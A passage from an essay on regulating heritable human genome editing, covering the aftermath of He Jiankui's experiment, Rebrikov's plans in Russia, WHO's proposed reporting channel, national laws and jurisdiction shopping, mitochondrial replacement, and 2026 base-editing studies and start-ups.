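The punishments usually cited as precedents also relied on governments. Martin Cline lost grants from NIH, a government agency, after his gene therapy experiments abroad. Hwang Woo-Suk, a South Korean researcher who falsely claimed to have cloned human embryos, lost his post and his grants, and a court convicted him of fraud and embezzlement. Greely hoped that shunning would add to such penalties, so that no ambitious researcher would see an experiment like He Jiankui's as "anything but a suicidal career move".

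### The inquiries into foreign colleagues

No foreign scientist is known to have received a public penalty. SUSTech's president wrote to Stanford accusing Quake of giving instructions on the experiment and its publicity. Stanford reviewed the conduct of Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut and cleared all three in April 2019, without releasing the details. Greely commented in STAT's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement* (2019) that he didn't think they had done anything wrong. He wished each had done more, and wished even more that science had created a framework that encouraged them to.

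Stanford's finding is reasonable if the university was asking whether its researchers had taken part in the experiment. It had no rule for judging whether they should have reported the experiment, because no institution had told scientists that they must report a colleague in another country.

Rice University opened an investigation into Deem in November 2018 and had announced no result by January 2020. An update to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a March 2022 STAT report that Rice had conducted an ethics investigation and that Deem had left the university. A source told STAT that Deem had regularly received data about the research subjects, including the edited children's DNA sequences. Deem denies this through his lawyers. A university can punish a scientist without publishing its findings, but other scientists then learn little about what conduct to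 avoid.

### He Jiankui's return

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and announced a new laboratory that November. In WIRED's *Baby Maker*, he said he had been working on a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. He also said that a pharmaceutical company had taken on the research and that funders were eager to help. He has published no results on the therapy. He is also talking about editing embryos again, this time to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

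Accounts conflict on whether he has a laboratory in Beijing. WIRED describes an independent one in the south of the city, but according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he admitted having no laboratory there, despite photographs he had posted. He says the government has confiscated his passport. According to another report the center reposted, scientists treat him as a pariah and he will not name his backers.

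Shunning He Jiankui has worked in the sense that he has no university post and has to describe his work to reporters instead of publishing it. But it hasn't changed his mind. In March 2025 he posted that ethics was "holding back scientific innovation and progress". If he has private backers, other scientists' refusal to work with him matters less than whether the Chinese authorities keep watching him.

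### Denis Rebrikov's plan in Russia

In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, chief geneticist at a large state fertility clinic in Moscow, told *Nature* he might transfer edited embryos before the end of the year if he got approval, according to Scientific American's *Russian Biologist Plans More CRISPR-Edited Babies*. Rebrikov wanted to disable CCR5, as He Jiankui had. When asked about efforts to ban such work in *Russian geneticist answers challenges to his plan to make gene-edited babies* (Cohen 2019), he replied, "We can't stop progress with words on paper."

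Cohen (2019), in *Embattled Russian scientist sharpens plans to create gene-edited babies*, describes growing pressure on Rebrikov. Foreign scientists and bioethicists called him irresponsible and a "cowboy". Egor Prokhortchouk, a genomics specialist in Moscow, found it strange that Russian scientists were not reacting, and pressed for a meeting in July. Sergey Kutsev, the health ministry's chief genetic adviser, hosted it, and a ministry official attended. The same month, the head of the WHO asked regulators everywhere not to approve heritable editing.

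By then Rebrikov had failed to find suitable women with HIV, so he turned to an inherited form of deafness. Critics pointed out that children with the mutation do well with cochlear implants. In September Kutsev said that Russian geneticists would ask the ministry for a moratorium (Loseva 2019, *In edit mode*). In October the ministry announced that permitting clinical use would be "a premature and irresponsible measure".

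Igor Korobko, an official at the ministry, said that an article in the newspaper *Kommersant* had prompted the statement, but added that WHO's recommendation meant a lot to Russia. The two explanations are compatible, because the article may have prompted the ministry to speak when it did, and WHO's position may have shaped what it said. *WHO Commends Russian Response to Proposed Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Brennan, 2019) reports that WHO's expert committee praised the ministry's response as a "reassuring example". In its 2021 recommendations, the committee cited the case as proof that governments had heeded the July appeal.

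The scientists' pressure worked because a ministry could refuse permission and Rebrikov had said he would not proceed without it. Korobko conceded that Russian law did not clearly prohibit the plan. But the ministry's ethics committee was unlikely to approve it, and Kutsev chaired that committee, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Will Putin Prevent Rebrikov from Attempting Heritable Genome Editing?*. Kutsev, Rebrikov's best-placed scientific critic, therefore also held a state office.

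It is less clear whether the ministry prevented a pregnancy or refused something that Rebrikov was years from attempting. He planned extensive safety tests before transferring any embryo. He had found five couples who might be suitable, but had met only one, and they had not committed. In October he was editing donated eggs in the laboratory, and repeated that he would start no pregnancy without regulatory approval, according to Scientific American's *Russian “CRISPR Baby” Scientist Has Started Editing Genes in Human Eggs*.

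His openness made all of this possible. Elena Grebenshchikova, a Russian bioethicist, told him at a public meeting that she was glad he had raised the subject. Most of his critics were understandably harsher, but if a field treats a scientist who asks permission as badly as one who hides his work, the next scientist has a reason to hide his.

### Ukraine and Turkey

Robin Lovell-Badge, who sat on WHO's expert committee, said in July 2021 that scientists in Ukraine and Turkey had also faced pressure to abandon controversial gene editing plans. The Associated Press report, carried by Medical Xpress, does not name the scientists or the people who pressured them. It also does not specify whether a ministry intervened or whether the plans involved heritable editing.

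Lovell-Badge was well placed to know about the cases and had little reason to invent them. But without these details, nobody can tell whether scientists stopped the plans themselves or persuaded a government to stop them, as in Russia. He seems to have thought such informal pressure inadequate, because he cited the cases while calling for a formal way to report concerns.

### WHO's proposed reporting channel

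Weeks after the Hong Kong summit, the presidents of three national academies asked for an international reporting mechanism. WHO's committee proposed one in 2021, drawing on a report it had commissioned on whistleblowing. Scientists would get a clear, confidential way to report concerns, a transparent process for investigating them, and support and protection for those who came forward. WHO would receive the reports, at least at first, and pass each one to the body best placed to investigate and discipline, such as a national regulator, ministry, academy, journal or funder.

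Such a system would have given Porteus somewhere to report his concern in January 2018. WHO could have passed it to China's health ministry, and officials could have asked the hospital about the ethics approval. If the signatures on it were forged, that question might have exposed the project. The channel would have been much less useful with confidants who sympathised with He Jiankui or thought the decision was his to make, unless scientists also had a duty to report.

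Greely favours a duty to report violations but finds it hard to specify. Scientists would need to know whether reasonable suspicion was enough, and whether to report only illegal work or unethical work too. He suggests protecting people who report in good faith from lawsuits. He also expects the office that handles reports to receive complaints from jealous rivals and disgruntled colleagues, and wonders who would want to sort through them.

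The WHO committee's plan also required money and partners. The committee wanted a network that would work wherever the research took place, which meant building investigative capacity in countries that lacked it. It acknowledged that there was little willingness to create new mechanisms, partly because resources were short, and proposed building on existing bodies. WHO also cannot compel a government to investigate.

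UN News' *UN reports 'leap forward' in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (2021) reported that WHO would gather participants to develop the reporting channel. There is no sign that it has opened. In May 2026, WHO's page on genome editing still listed reporting illegal or unethical work as a challenge. A scientist who heard of a secret pregnancy today would probably have much the same difficulty as Porteus did.

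### The dismissals of November 2026

In a recent Chinese case, an authority knew about a serious problem, but for more than a year it imposed only a small penalty. In March 2025, a six-year-old girl with a mutation that affected her brain's development received an experimental gene-editing treatment at a Shanghai hospital. She died days later from a severe immune reaction (The Straits Times, *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire*, 2026). The treatment was meant to help only her, so the rule against heritable editing did not apply. Her parents had paid more than $800,000 towards the experiment and reportedly did not fully understand the risks (The Straits Times, *Chinese university investigating girl's death in gene-editing trial*, 2026).

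The hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority. The lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, received no public sanction and published a paper in *Nature* that did not mention the girl, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). In July 2026, *Science* and Retraction Watch revealed her death, using official documents and her parents' account. The university began an inquiry within days.

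On 13 November state television reported the results of an investigation by a Shanghai task force. The authorities had dismissed Qiu and another leading researcher and barred both from government science projects for five years. Several other people were removed from their posts, demoted or warned. According to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026), the investigation found that the researchers had failed to flag warning signs from a safety study in primates and had not disclosed conflicts of interest, though they had not fabricated data. It also found that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial without enough safety evidence and that the consent documents did not highlight the risk of death.

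The Chinese state can impose penalties that a journal or a summit committee cannot, and in this case it disciplined people beyond the two lead researchers. But the dismissals came 20 months after the girl died and less than four months after the press reported it. He Jiankui's dismissal and trial also followed press coverage. Publicity seems to have been a major reason for the punishment in both cases, which is a problem for a confidential reporting channel. A ministry that receives a private warning can also settle the matter privately, with a small fine, unless the channel's rules require it to publish its findings.

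## National laws and work moved abroad

Governments stopped He Jiankui and Denis Rebrikov, and scientists alone probably could not have. But a government can normally act only against work on its own territory, and a scientist or company may be able to move the work to the country whose rules are weakest or least enforced, a practice called jurisdiction shopping. Helen O'Neill argued in 2019 that national laws already amounted to a global ban on heritable editing. She was nearly right on paper, but a clinic could still operate in a country those laws didn't cover.

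### Which countries prohibit heritable editing

The most thorough survey, by Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, covered 106 countries. The researchers collected laws, regulations, guidelines, professional codes and treaties, and sorted each country by what its texts allow. One of them gave the results in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*:

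| Policy on heritable editing in 2020 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 |
| Unclear | 3 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 |
| No relevant policy | 28 |

Of the 78 countries with a relevant policy, 75 prohibit heritable editing, which the researchers who surveyed them call a near consensus. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reported in November that there was still no country whose law explicitly permitted it. But the share that prohibits it falls to about 71% if the 28 surveyed countries without a relevant policy are counted, and the survey left out nearly ninety other countries. General rules on medicine may still apply in those 28, but officials there have no clear grounds to refuse, so someone looking for a place to open a clinic will be more interested in these countries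 than in the 75.

The 75 prohibitions also vary a lot in strength. The legal texts are in Baylis and colleagues' *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (2020). Altering the DNA of a human germline cell carries up to five years in prison in Germany and up to fifteen in Greece. India and Malaysia rely on guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws and easier to amend, as *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* points out. Belarus counts as prohibiting heritable editing only because it bans all embryo research, and the Vatican counts because of a moral instruction.

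The five countries with possible exceptions are Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates. Panama punishes genetic manipulation unless its purpose is to remove or reduce a genetic defect or serious illness. So editing to prevent disease, the use most scientists would consider first, may well be legal there.

In *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) told a critic of their survey that they had categorized texts without speculating about how courts might rule on them. Their figures therefore show what rules countries have written down, but not which countries would catch people who break them.

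Countries have written much less about embryo editing research. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 11 countries explicitly permit it, 23 prohibit it (4 of them with exceptions), 6 have unclear policies and 56 have none. A laboratory that wants to practise editing embryos therefore has far more countries to choose from than a clinic that wants to transfer edited embryos.

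### The Oviedo Convention

One binding treaty, the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, prohibits heritable editing. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the "aim is not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants".

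By 14 November 2025, 31 countries had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Armenia had joined a month earlier. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine had signed but not ratified. Britain, Germany and Russia had not signed, nor had the United States, Japan or Canada, which are outside the Council but were free to sign. Some of the absent countries, including Germany, have strict laws of their own, so the list of members understates how widely Europe prohibits heritable editing. Denmark ratified but excluded Greenland and the Faroe Islands, where its own law against transferring edited embryos doesn't apply either.

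The Council reviewed Article 13 after CRISPR made it relevant in practice. In *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022), its bioethics committee decided that the conditions for changing the article were not met, and published clarifications instead. The ban covers research as well as treatment. Nobody may use edited embryos, eggs, sperm or the cells that produce them for procreation, though a country may approve laboratory research on them. The treaty draws the same line between research and pregnancy as the scientists' summits did.

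### The United States

Congress restricts heritable editing through a clause it adds to the yearly budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve trials of new drugs and gene therapies. No federal statute directly makes heritable editing a crime.

A company that wants to test a new product on people must first apply to the FDA, and it may normally start 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The clause forbids the FDA from spending money to acknowledge any application for research in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". The law then treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never begin and the trial can't lawfully start, no matter how good the evidence is.

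Congress first passed the clause in 2015, with little discussion, and has to renew it every year. Legislators briefly removed it in 2019. In June 2026 the House passed a 2027 budget bill that still contained it (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). Congress had not finished that budget by September, when it approved a stopgap to fund the government until 11 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps usually carry over the conditions of the previous budget, as the one in *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025) did, so the clause is presumably still in force. An annual budget bill is an odd place for a rule about future generations, because the rule could be dropped in a negotiation about farm spending.

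The clause may also have a gap, because it mentions embryos but scientists could edit sperm or eggs before fertilisation. The University of Illinois's *Paper: Congress must clarify limits of gene-editing technologies* describes this argument, which the legal scholars Jacob Sherkow and Glenn Cohen made with the physician Eli Adashi in 2020. Sherkow says there are strong arguments that the plain text does not cover such editing. He adds that people who object to destroying embryos have not raised the same objection to editing sperm and eggs, so Congress might choose to treat the two differently.

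The clause covers embryos "created" to include a heritable change as well as embryos modified afterwards, which weakens the argument. A laboratory that fertilises an egg with edited sperm has arguably created such an embryo. Even if a court agreed that the gap exists, a company would gain only the right to have its application considered, and the FDA could still refuse it on safety grounds.

### Britain

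Britain regulates embryo research and fertility treatment under one statute, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, amended in 2008. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses both, and it can allow a laboratory to edit embryos and study them for up to 14 days. But the Act forbids anyone to place an embryo in a woman unless it is a "permitted embryo". A permitted embryo must come from a permitted egg and permitted sperm, and it does not qualify if the DNA of any of its cells has been altered.

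British law does not have the gap that Sherkow sees in American law, because its definition begins with the egg and sperm. The ban also stays in force unless Parliament repeals it. Researchers benefit because they know that their licensed work is legal and where the Act requires them to stop. Of the four countries' rules, Britain's fit the scientists' own norm best.

### China before and after 2018

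China had a rule against heritable editing fifteen years before the twins were born. In 2003, its science and health ministries issued ethical guidelines that allowed research on embryos for up to 14 days and prohibited implanting them afterwards. But according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, penalties under such rules were often limited to official criticism or a warning. This is why prosecutors in Shenzhen had to charge He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence.

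The government soon wrote the prohibition into law. The Civil Code of May 2020 requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and ethical principles and not to endanger anyone's health. In December 2020 an amendment to the criminal law made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo in a person or an animal. Laboratory research on embryos remains legal. New rules extended ethics review in 2023, and since 1 May 2026 State Council regulations have governed clinical research on new biomedical technologies in general.

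In July 2024 a national ethics committee in China added guidelines on genome editing research. They call clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible and do not allow it. The committee would consider it only once safety and effectiveness were settled and there was "a broad social consensus". These conditions are worded much like those of the 2015 Washington summit, and China kept the consensus condition after later summits had dropped it. *Regulatory framework* nevertheless finds the tone of the new guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier policy.

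China now probably has a stronger legal ban than the United States, but its supervision is weak because three agencies (for health, medical products and science) share responsibility for genome editing and none leads. Chinese legal scholars quoted in *Regulatory framework* worry that each agency can leave a problem to the others. The hospital ethics committees that carry out the reviews often include members who aren't trained to do so.

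### South Africa

In May 2024, South Africa's health department issued research ethics guidelines with a section on heritable editing. The section was written in a more encouraging tone than other countries had used. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns and asked for wider consultation. In 2025 the National Health Research Ethics Council, which is responsible for the guidelines, withdrew the section. The council has said that neither the guidelines nor the country's National Health Act authorises heritable editing as therapy.

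Lawyers disagree about whether the Act prohibits it. Section 57 bans "reproductive cloning", which the Act defines as "manipulation of genetic material in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being". A clinic that edits an embryo and transfers it seems to do that. But the heading and the rest of the section are about cloning, which most people understand as making a genetic copy of a person, and an edited child is not a copy of anyone. Baylis and colleagues reproduced the section in their tables but did not classify it either way.

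Researchers, lawyers and others discussed whether to permit heritable editing at the *6th National Cell & Gene Therapy Conference* in Pretoria in late October 2026. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, cited a recent South African court ruling on choosing a child's sex in IVF for non-medical reasons. He argued that decisions about heritable editing should likewise fall under the constitutional right to reproductive autonomy, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. He and his colleague Sheetal Soni wanted proper legislation that did not presume an outcome. According to Wits University, the meeting reached no decision and began a wider consultation.

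If a court accepted Thaldar's argument before parliament acted, a single lawsuit could make heritable editing legal in South Africa without the agreement of either the public or scientists. The summit statements, journal policies and moratorium proposals are all based on the assumption that permission would follow a deliberate national decision.

### How work moves to the weakest rule

Embryo editing involves at least four parties, and they need not be in the same country. Suppose a company in New York wants to sell the service to a couple from Germany:

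| Party | Where it operates | What the law there stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | United States | An FDA-approved trial | Raising money and developing the method |
| Laboratory | United States or Britain | Pregnancies | Editing embryos, with private money or a licence |
| Clinic | A country with no policy | Nothing specific | Transferring the embryo |
| Couple | Germany | Editing or using edited germ cells in Germany | Travelling abroad and coming home pregnant |

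The company does everything before the embryo transfer in countries that allow that work, so the clinic only has to transfer the embryo. Germany's criminal law is strict, but it normally applies to acts in Germany, and the couple did none of this there. By the time they return, officials can only deal with a pregnancy or a child. An edited child is born even though every country with a prohibition has enforced it.

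Start-ups are already working on the first two steps. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) describes one of them, Origin Genomics in New York. Patients also travel for fertility treatment they can't get at home. WPLG's *South Florida couple's IVF journey leads to overseas fertility procedure* (2026) reports on one couple who went across the world for a procedure that American doctors could not provide.

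Some countries make the route harder by controlling embryos at the border. Australia makes it an offence to import or export an embryo with a heritable alteration, or to place one in a woman. Zambia requires a minister's approval to import or export any human embryo, and Nigeria bans the trade altogether. But a company can avoid these controls by sending its staff to edit the embryos at the foreign clinic, since CRISPR's ingredients are cheap and easy to carry. To stop that, a country would have to apply its ban to what its companies and citizens do abroad, as many countries do with bribery.

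He Jiankui did his experiment in his own country and broke its guidelines. That makes it a poor example of "ethical dumping", as some commentators have described it, because the term means moving research that strict countries would forbid to a laxer one. Three-person IVF is a much better test of whether researchers move work abroad to avoid strict laws.

### Three-person IVF

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In three-person IVF, also called mitochondrial replacement, an embryologist moves the nucleus from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The father's sperm then fertilises the egg. The child gets nearly all of its DNA from the parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor.

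Nobody rewrites any DNA letters, so this is not genome editing. But a daughter will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, and the technique therefore raises similar questions about inheritance. Countries have answered them very differently:

- **United States:** The budget clause has kept the technique out of American clinics, although legislators debated in 2019 whether it should apply.
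- **Britain:** Since 2015, regulations have exempted "mitochondrial donation" from the ban on altered embryos. The regulator must first find, for each named woman, a significant risk that her child would have serious mitochondrial disease.
- **China:** Under ethical principles of 2003, doctors may not transfer egg nuclei to treat infertility until the technique's safety problems have been solved.
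- **Thailand:** A 2015 law bans creating or using an embryo with genetic material from more than two people.

The first birth after mitochondrial replacement, in 2016, showed how little these differences restrain a determined doctor. The mother had lost two children to mitochondrial disease. She and her husband were Jordanian, and their doctor, John Zhang, was based in New York, but his team transferred the embryo in Mexico. Zhang later discussed opening a clinic with He Jiankui. Mexico's health regulations allow research on assisted fertilisation only for infertility that can't be solved any other way, which Baylis and colleagues classed as a prohibition of heritable editing. Zhang's procedure was meant to prevent a disease, so it arguably broke the regulations, but nobody enforced them.

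British clinicians moved much more slowly. The Newcastle Fertility Centre reported in July 2025 that eight children had been born after mitochondrial donation over five years, all within the licensing system.

Meanwhile, clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas began selling the technique to women who had no mitochondrial disease, according to a *Nature* investigation summarised in Liu (2026), *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* ("Safety of mitochondrial replacement therapy in dispute"). The clinics tell older women that a young donor's mitochondria will improve their chances with IVF. A clinic in Kyiv, BioTexCom, advertised packages starting at $7,400. Ukraine has signed but never ratified the Oviedo Convention, and Baylis and colleagues could not determine whether its law prohibits heritable editing.

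There is hardly any evidence that the treatment works for infertility. In a 2023 study of 25 women, 3 of the 6 under 36 gave birth, as did 3 of the 19 aged 36 to 39. In a 2019 study, 1 participant in 30 had a baby. Neither study had a comparison group. Robin Lovell-Badge told *Nature* that there was "almost no evidence" that these patients' mitochondria were too few or faulty. Researchers have also found heart and muscle problems in adult mice that carried two kinds of mitochondrial DNA. Doctors fear that many children have been born this way without anyone monitoring their health, so even serious harm might take years to be discovered.

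This history should worry people who want to allow heritable editing in a few rare cases. Britain's conditions seem to have worked in Britain, but the clinics abroad have ignored both the restriction to serious disease and the demand for evidence. They can also benefit from the technique's reputation for preventing disease. This suggests that a strict pathway in one country will not keep a technique within the same limits elsewhere. It does not show that British licensing caused the sales, since the first birth came before Newcastle's and the clinics had their own commercial motive.

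Heritable editing might spread more slowly. Clinics can't cite a licensed use anywhere, and very few couples need it to avoid disease, whereas women with age-related infertility are a much larger market. That difference in market size would disappear if companies began selling edits for general health or for traits that parents want.

*Legal reflections* warned that legalising mitochondrial replacement would probably lead Britain to permit edits to the DNA in the nucleus. More than ten years after the 2015 regulations legalised the technique, Britain still has not permitted such edits.

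### What states did with the WHO framework

WHO's 2021 framework addressed the practice of moving research to countries with weaker rules. Besides the registry and the reporting channel, its expert committee recommended that genome editing research take place only in countries with proper oversight. The committee also proposed international collaboration on rules, fairer access and licensing, public education and a common set of ethical values. Countries without a law on heritable editing could use the framework to guide them in writing one.

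The framework is only advice, and no state has to follow it or explain why it hasn't. WHO had not published the promised three-year review by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026), which describes global governance as fragmented and largely voluntary. Without the review, it is hard to name a country that changed its law because of WHO. China and South Africa both issued guidelines in 2024, but the key sentence in China's closely follows wording from the 2015 summit, and South Africa withdrew the relevant section a year later.

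### A treaty or flexible national rules

Darnovsky argues that, with 70 countries already prohibiting heritable editing outright, "a global agreement could be within reach". Under a treaty, those countries would only have to promise to keep laws they already have. The treaty would also make the laws more durable, because a government that wanted to permit heritable editing would have to withdraw publicly. The American ban, by contrast, could lapse through a change to one year's budget.

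A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and a clinic will look for one that has not. The Oviedo Convention gained 31 members in 28 years, most of them in Europe. A country that earns money from foreign fertility patients has some reason to stay out, and members can do little about that unless the treaty includes penalties for non-members.

The count may also overstate how much countries agree. Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019), in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, regard differences in values and health care around the world as a central problem for international governance. Some countries object to any change to descendants' genes, while others object mainly to the present risks. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) therefore expects countries to diverge if the technique proves safe and effective. A permanent ban would put off countries concerned mainly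 about risk, and a treaty with exceptions would put off those opposed to any change. The Oviedo Convention allows members to opt out of provisions that conflict with their existing law. Armenia used this to keep letting parents with three children of the same sex choose the sex of the next. Such opt-outs attract members but could leave a ban on editing with little force.

National rules are easier to adapt, as Britain showed when it made a narrow exception for mitochondrial disease. They also leave the decision with legislators whom voters can remove. But one country's choice affects the others, as the 2015 summit committee warned. In 2020 the National Academies' commission held that both national and international governance had to be in place before any clinical use.

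A narrower agreement might be easier to reach than a treaty on whether heritable editing is right. Countries could promise to apply their own bans to their companies' work abroad, and to refuse the procedure to patients whose home country prohibits it. A country that hoped to permit editing one day could sign and still do so later. The agreement would not apply to a clinic in a country that did not sign, but it would cut that clinic off from the foreign companies covered by it, which are likely to have most of the money and skill.

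## Keeping the rule when the technique improves and companies enter

In 2025 several American start-ups announced or explored plans to edit human embryos. A year later, two university laboratories reported that base editing does much less damage to an embryo than standard CRISPR. Scientists now have to defend the rule against companies with a better tool, whereas earlier challenges came from individuals using a crude one.

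### Why "not yet safe" weakens

People oppose heritable editing for different reasons. Some think nobody should choose a descendant's genes, and others fear a market in taller or cleverer children. Many scientists would allow it as soon as it worked reliably. All of them can agree that it is not yet safe, so committees have relied heavily on that reason. That agreement weakens as the technique improves, and people with other objections then have to win an argument they had been able to postpone.

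One way to keep the rule as the technique improves is to ask for more evidence. In November 2025 the three gene therapy organisations that had called for a ten-year moratorium that May issued a new statement through ISCT. They called it "neither rational nor responsible" to go ahead without safety data from several generations of non-human primates. Monkeys take years to mature, so such a study could easily last a decade. The organisations added that ethical and governance concerns would remain even then. That is candid, but it gives companies little reason to wait, because a company could pay for the study, get good results and still be told not to proceed.

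Safety will probably always be an argument for keeping the rule. Ana Iltis, a bioethicist at Wake Forest University, told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2026) that some harmful effects might not be evident until after birth. But doctors faced the same uncertainty with IVF in 1978 and went ahead. Some will accept it again once the laboratory results look good enough.

### Chromosome damage in 2020

In 2020 the laboratory results looked very poor. Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University fertilised healthy eggs with sperm from men who carried a mutation in EYS, a gene linked to hereditary blindness. The researchers cut the faulty copy with CRISPR, hoping the embryo would repair it by copying the healthy one. Some embryos did, but Zimmer reports that the repair failed in about half, and some of those lost long stretches of DNA or the entire chromosome. Egli said the cut had "absolutely catastrophic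 consequences".

Another group targeted a gene on chromosome 6 and found abnormalities on that chromosome in 8 of 25 samples, according to *CRISPR-Cas and Its Wide-Ranging Applications*, which counts at least three such reports that year. CRISPR had cut where the researchers wanted it to, but very early embryos are bad at repairing DNA cut through both strands, and a more accurate guide does not improve the repair. *Asymmetric attrition and secondary chromosome destabilization after double-strand breaks*, published in June 2026, again found that embryos often left cut chromosomes unrepaired or repaired them wrongly.

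This gave the rule a simple technical defence. Anyone who used standard CRISPR on embryos risked destroying whole chromosomes, whatever they thought about ethics.

### The base editing studies of June 2026

A base editor is a version of Cas9 that nicks only one strand of DNA, joined to an enzyme that changes a letter near the nick. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos*, had already tried base editing on embryos that could not develop. Egli's group added a detailed comparison with standard CRISPR at the same places in the genome.

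Jerabek, Kim and colleagues posted the results as a preprint, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, on 1 June 2026. They targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, which help make fetal haemoglobin. They chose these genes because other researchers had already tested guides for them in body cells, not to treat anyone. When they injected the editor as a finished protein into fertilised eggs, 61% of the 77 cells they examined had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one copy, and 16% had no edit.

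| | Standard CRISPR | Base editing |
|---|---|---|
| Cells checked for broken chromosomes | 23 | 117 |
| Breaks found at the target genes | About 25 | None |
| Tests for large deletions at the target genes | 48 | 151 |
| Large deletions confirmed | 2 | None |
| Tests that gave no result, possibly because the DNA was missing | 17 | None |

The preprint also reports several problems. The team took single cells from nine embryos at the four-cell stage or later, and seven of those embryos were mosaic, which would make a clinic's tests unreliable. With the guide for the haemoglobin genes, the editor also changed DNA at 11 of 14 suspected sites elsewhere in the genome, including about 37% of the DNA that the team read at the worst site. The PCSK9 guide caused almost no such errors. None of 19 embryos injected with RNA encoding the editor got past the first few cell divisions, whereas about a third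 of those injected with the editor as a protein developed normally for several days.

Jerabek and colleagues think better guides could avoid many of the stray edits. To prevent mosaicism, they would have to edit about 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation, before the egg copies its DNA. They call clinical use "premature" and note that neither edit would qualify under the national academies' 2020 criteria, which allow only common, naturally occurring variants.

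The claim in the preprint's title did not hold up. *Nature* published the study on 9 September, and Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reported that large chromosomal deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR. This should not have been a great surprise, because *Large DNA deletions occur during DNA repair at 20-fold lower frequency* (2024) had already compared base editors with standard Cas9 in other cells. The preprint confirmed two large deletions in 48 tests of standard CRISPR. At a twentieth of that rate, 151 tests of base editing would be expected to produce fewer than one. A company that had read only the June preprint would have thought base editing safer than it is.

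Egli now says it is "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients, and hopes the findings will discourage inappropriate use. Base editing has removed most of the problem from 2020 but has not solved mosaicism.

The second study appeared in *Nature* on 25 June. Kathy Niakan's group at the University of Cambridge used base editing to switch off a gene called NANOG in donated embryos. Without it, the embryos could not form the cells that later become the body, but they still formed those that become the placenta and yolk sac. In mice, losing the gene also disrupts the yolk sac, so scientists could not have learned this from mice alone. Niakan's team had earlier concluded that nobody should use standard CRISPR to correct genes in embryos because it can damage chromosomes, and found that base editing carried a far lower risk.

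The two groups work under different arrangements. The Cambridge researchers had a licence from the British fertility regulator and approval from an ethics committee, and most of their money came from Wellcome, a charitable foundation. They let the embryos die within six and a half days. The Columbia group could not use federal money. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, the group relied on a Prague research institute, an American stem cell foundation, a Korean fund and the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction.

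The next stage will be supported by another company, Nucleus Genomics, which screens IVF embryos for disease and also looks at genes linked to height and intelligence. It has advertised in New York's subway with the slogan "have your best baby". One of its executives, Nathan Treff, is an author of the Columbia study. The researchers plan to look for ways to avoid mosaicism and to try editing embryos of about 100 cells, the stage at which clinics normally test and freeze them. If that worked, a clinic could test first and edit only the embryos that carried a disease. But the editing tool would have to reach every cell that mattered, which seems harder than reaching a single egg.

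### Four companies

Manhattan Genomics, then called Manhattan Project, was the first company to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies, according to Michigan Public. Its founders were Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur and former partner of He Jiankui, and Eriona Hysolli, who had run biological research at Colossal Biosciences, a company that tries to revive extinct species. Its stated goal was to end genetic disease (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). In October 2025 the company announced a group of scientific advisers, including a prominent fertility doctor, but it had stopped work by the end of the year. Tie blamed "co-founder conflict". Hysolli said they had split over a company that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, according to Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*,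 a hostile but detailed account from the Center for Genetics and Society.

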